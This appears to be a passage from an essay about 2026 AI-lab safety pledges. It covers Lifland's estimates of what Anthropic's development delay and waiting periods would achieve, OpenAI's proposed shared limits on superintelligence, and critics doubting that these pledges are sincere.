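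Lifland (2026) of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the model behind this estimate slightly understated the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's staff can continue other research and improve their methods during the delay, which gives the next model a better starting point.

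Waiting periods do more, because they interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next one:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

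Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he generously assumed that companies would apply the longer wait to every small improvement. The figures also measure only time. If Anthropic uses six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be more useful than the two or three days suggest. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, similarly objected that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which a count of days leaves out. Moving them would also reverse, within one company, some of the kind of drift that Kokotajlo complained about at OpenAI.

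Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but disagreed with Amodei about how much time people need. Amodei thought the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thought this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. He wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiated one. The main question is how hard alignment is. Amodei's plan is reasonable if a year or two of careful work would solve it, but only postpones the danger slightly if it would take ten.

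Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities, and to loosen them as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They also warned that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

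That goes further than the Superalignment team did in July 2023. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever thought people could lose control if alignment wasn't solved, and expected a solution to make superintelligence usable. Altman and Brockman now thought that solving alignment might not be enough. They wrote this two and a half years after Leike and Sutskever left, though they could draw on Pachocki's proposal from the week before, which Altman had called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

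Their proposal also required less sacrifice than Amodei's delay, because the limits depend on other companies agreeing to them. According to Constantin, the suggested limits would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking, so the limit might not cover the abilities that worry people most.

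### Were they sincere?

Several critics doubted that the warnings meant much. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared Altman's statement to a headline from a satirical newspaper and wrote, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Amodei had just shown that a leading company could delay a model on its own, and OpenAI had shelved one itself. Both decisions weakened the usual reply to such criticism, which is that if OpenAI slowed down alone, its competitors would overtake it and nobody would be safer.

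In September, paddo had made the same complaint about Amodei more sharply. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving AI, and Amodei agreed with him about the danger but published a plan to keep building. paddo therefore made two claims about the statement "I agree with Jacob": that it "cost nothing and changed nothing", and that it let Amodei keep control of the technology. The first claim was no longer true by December, since Anthropic had accepted a delay, outside evaluators and a waiting period. The claim about control holds up better, because Amodei still rejected a pause and Anthropic was still deciding for itself how fast to go.

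Mowshowitz, who thinks the safety standards Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate", made a different objection. Anthropic has the most influence over competitors when it is in the lead, but Amodei admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, so he could be sincere about the danger and still make it worse.

The two companies were also skeptical of each other's warnings. In late November, Amodei accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Five days later, he and Altman were both asking for limits on AI, in separate documents that measured progress differently.
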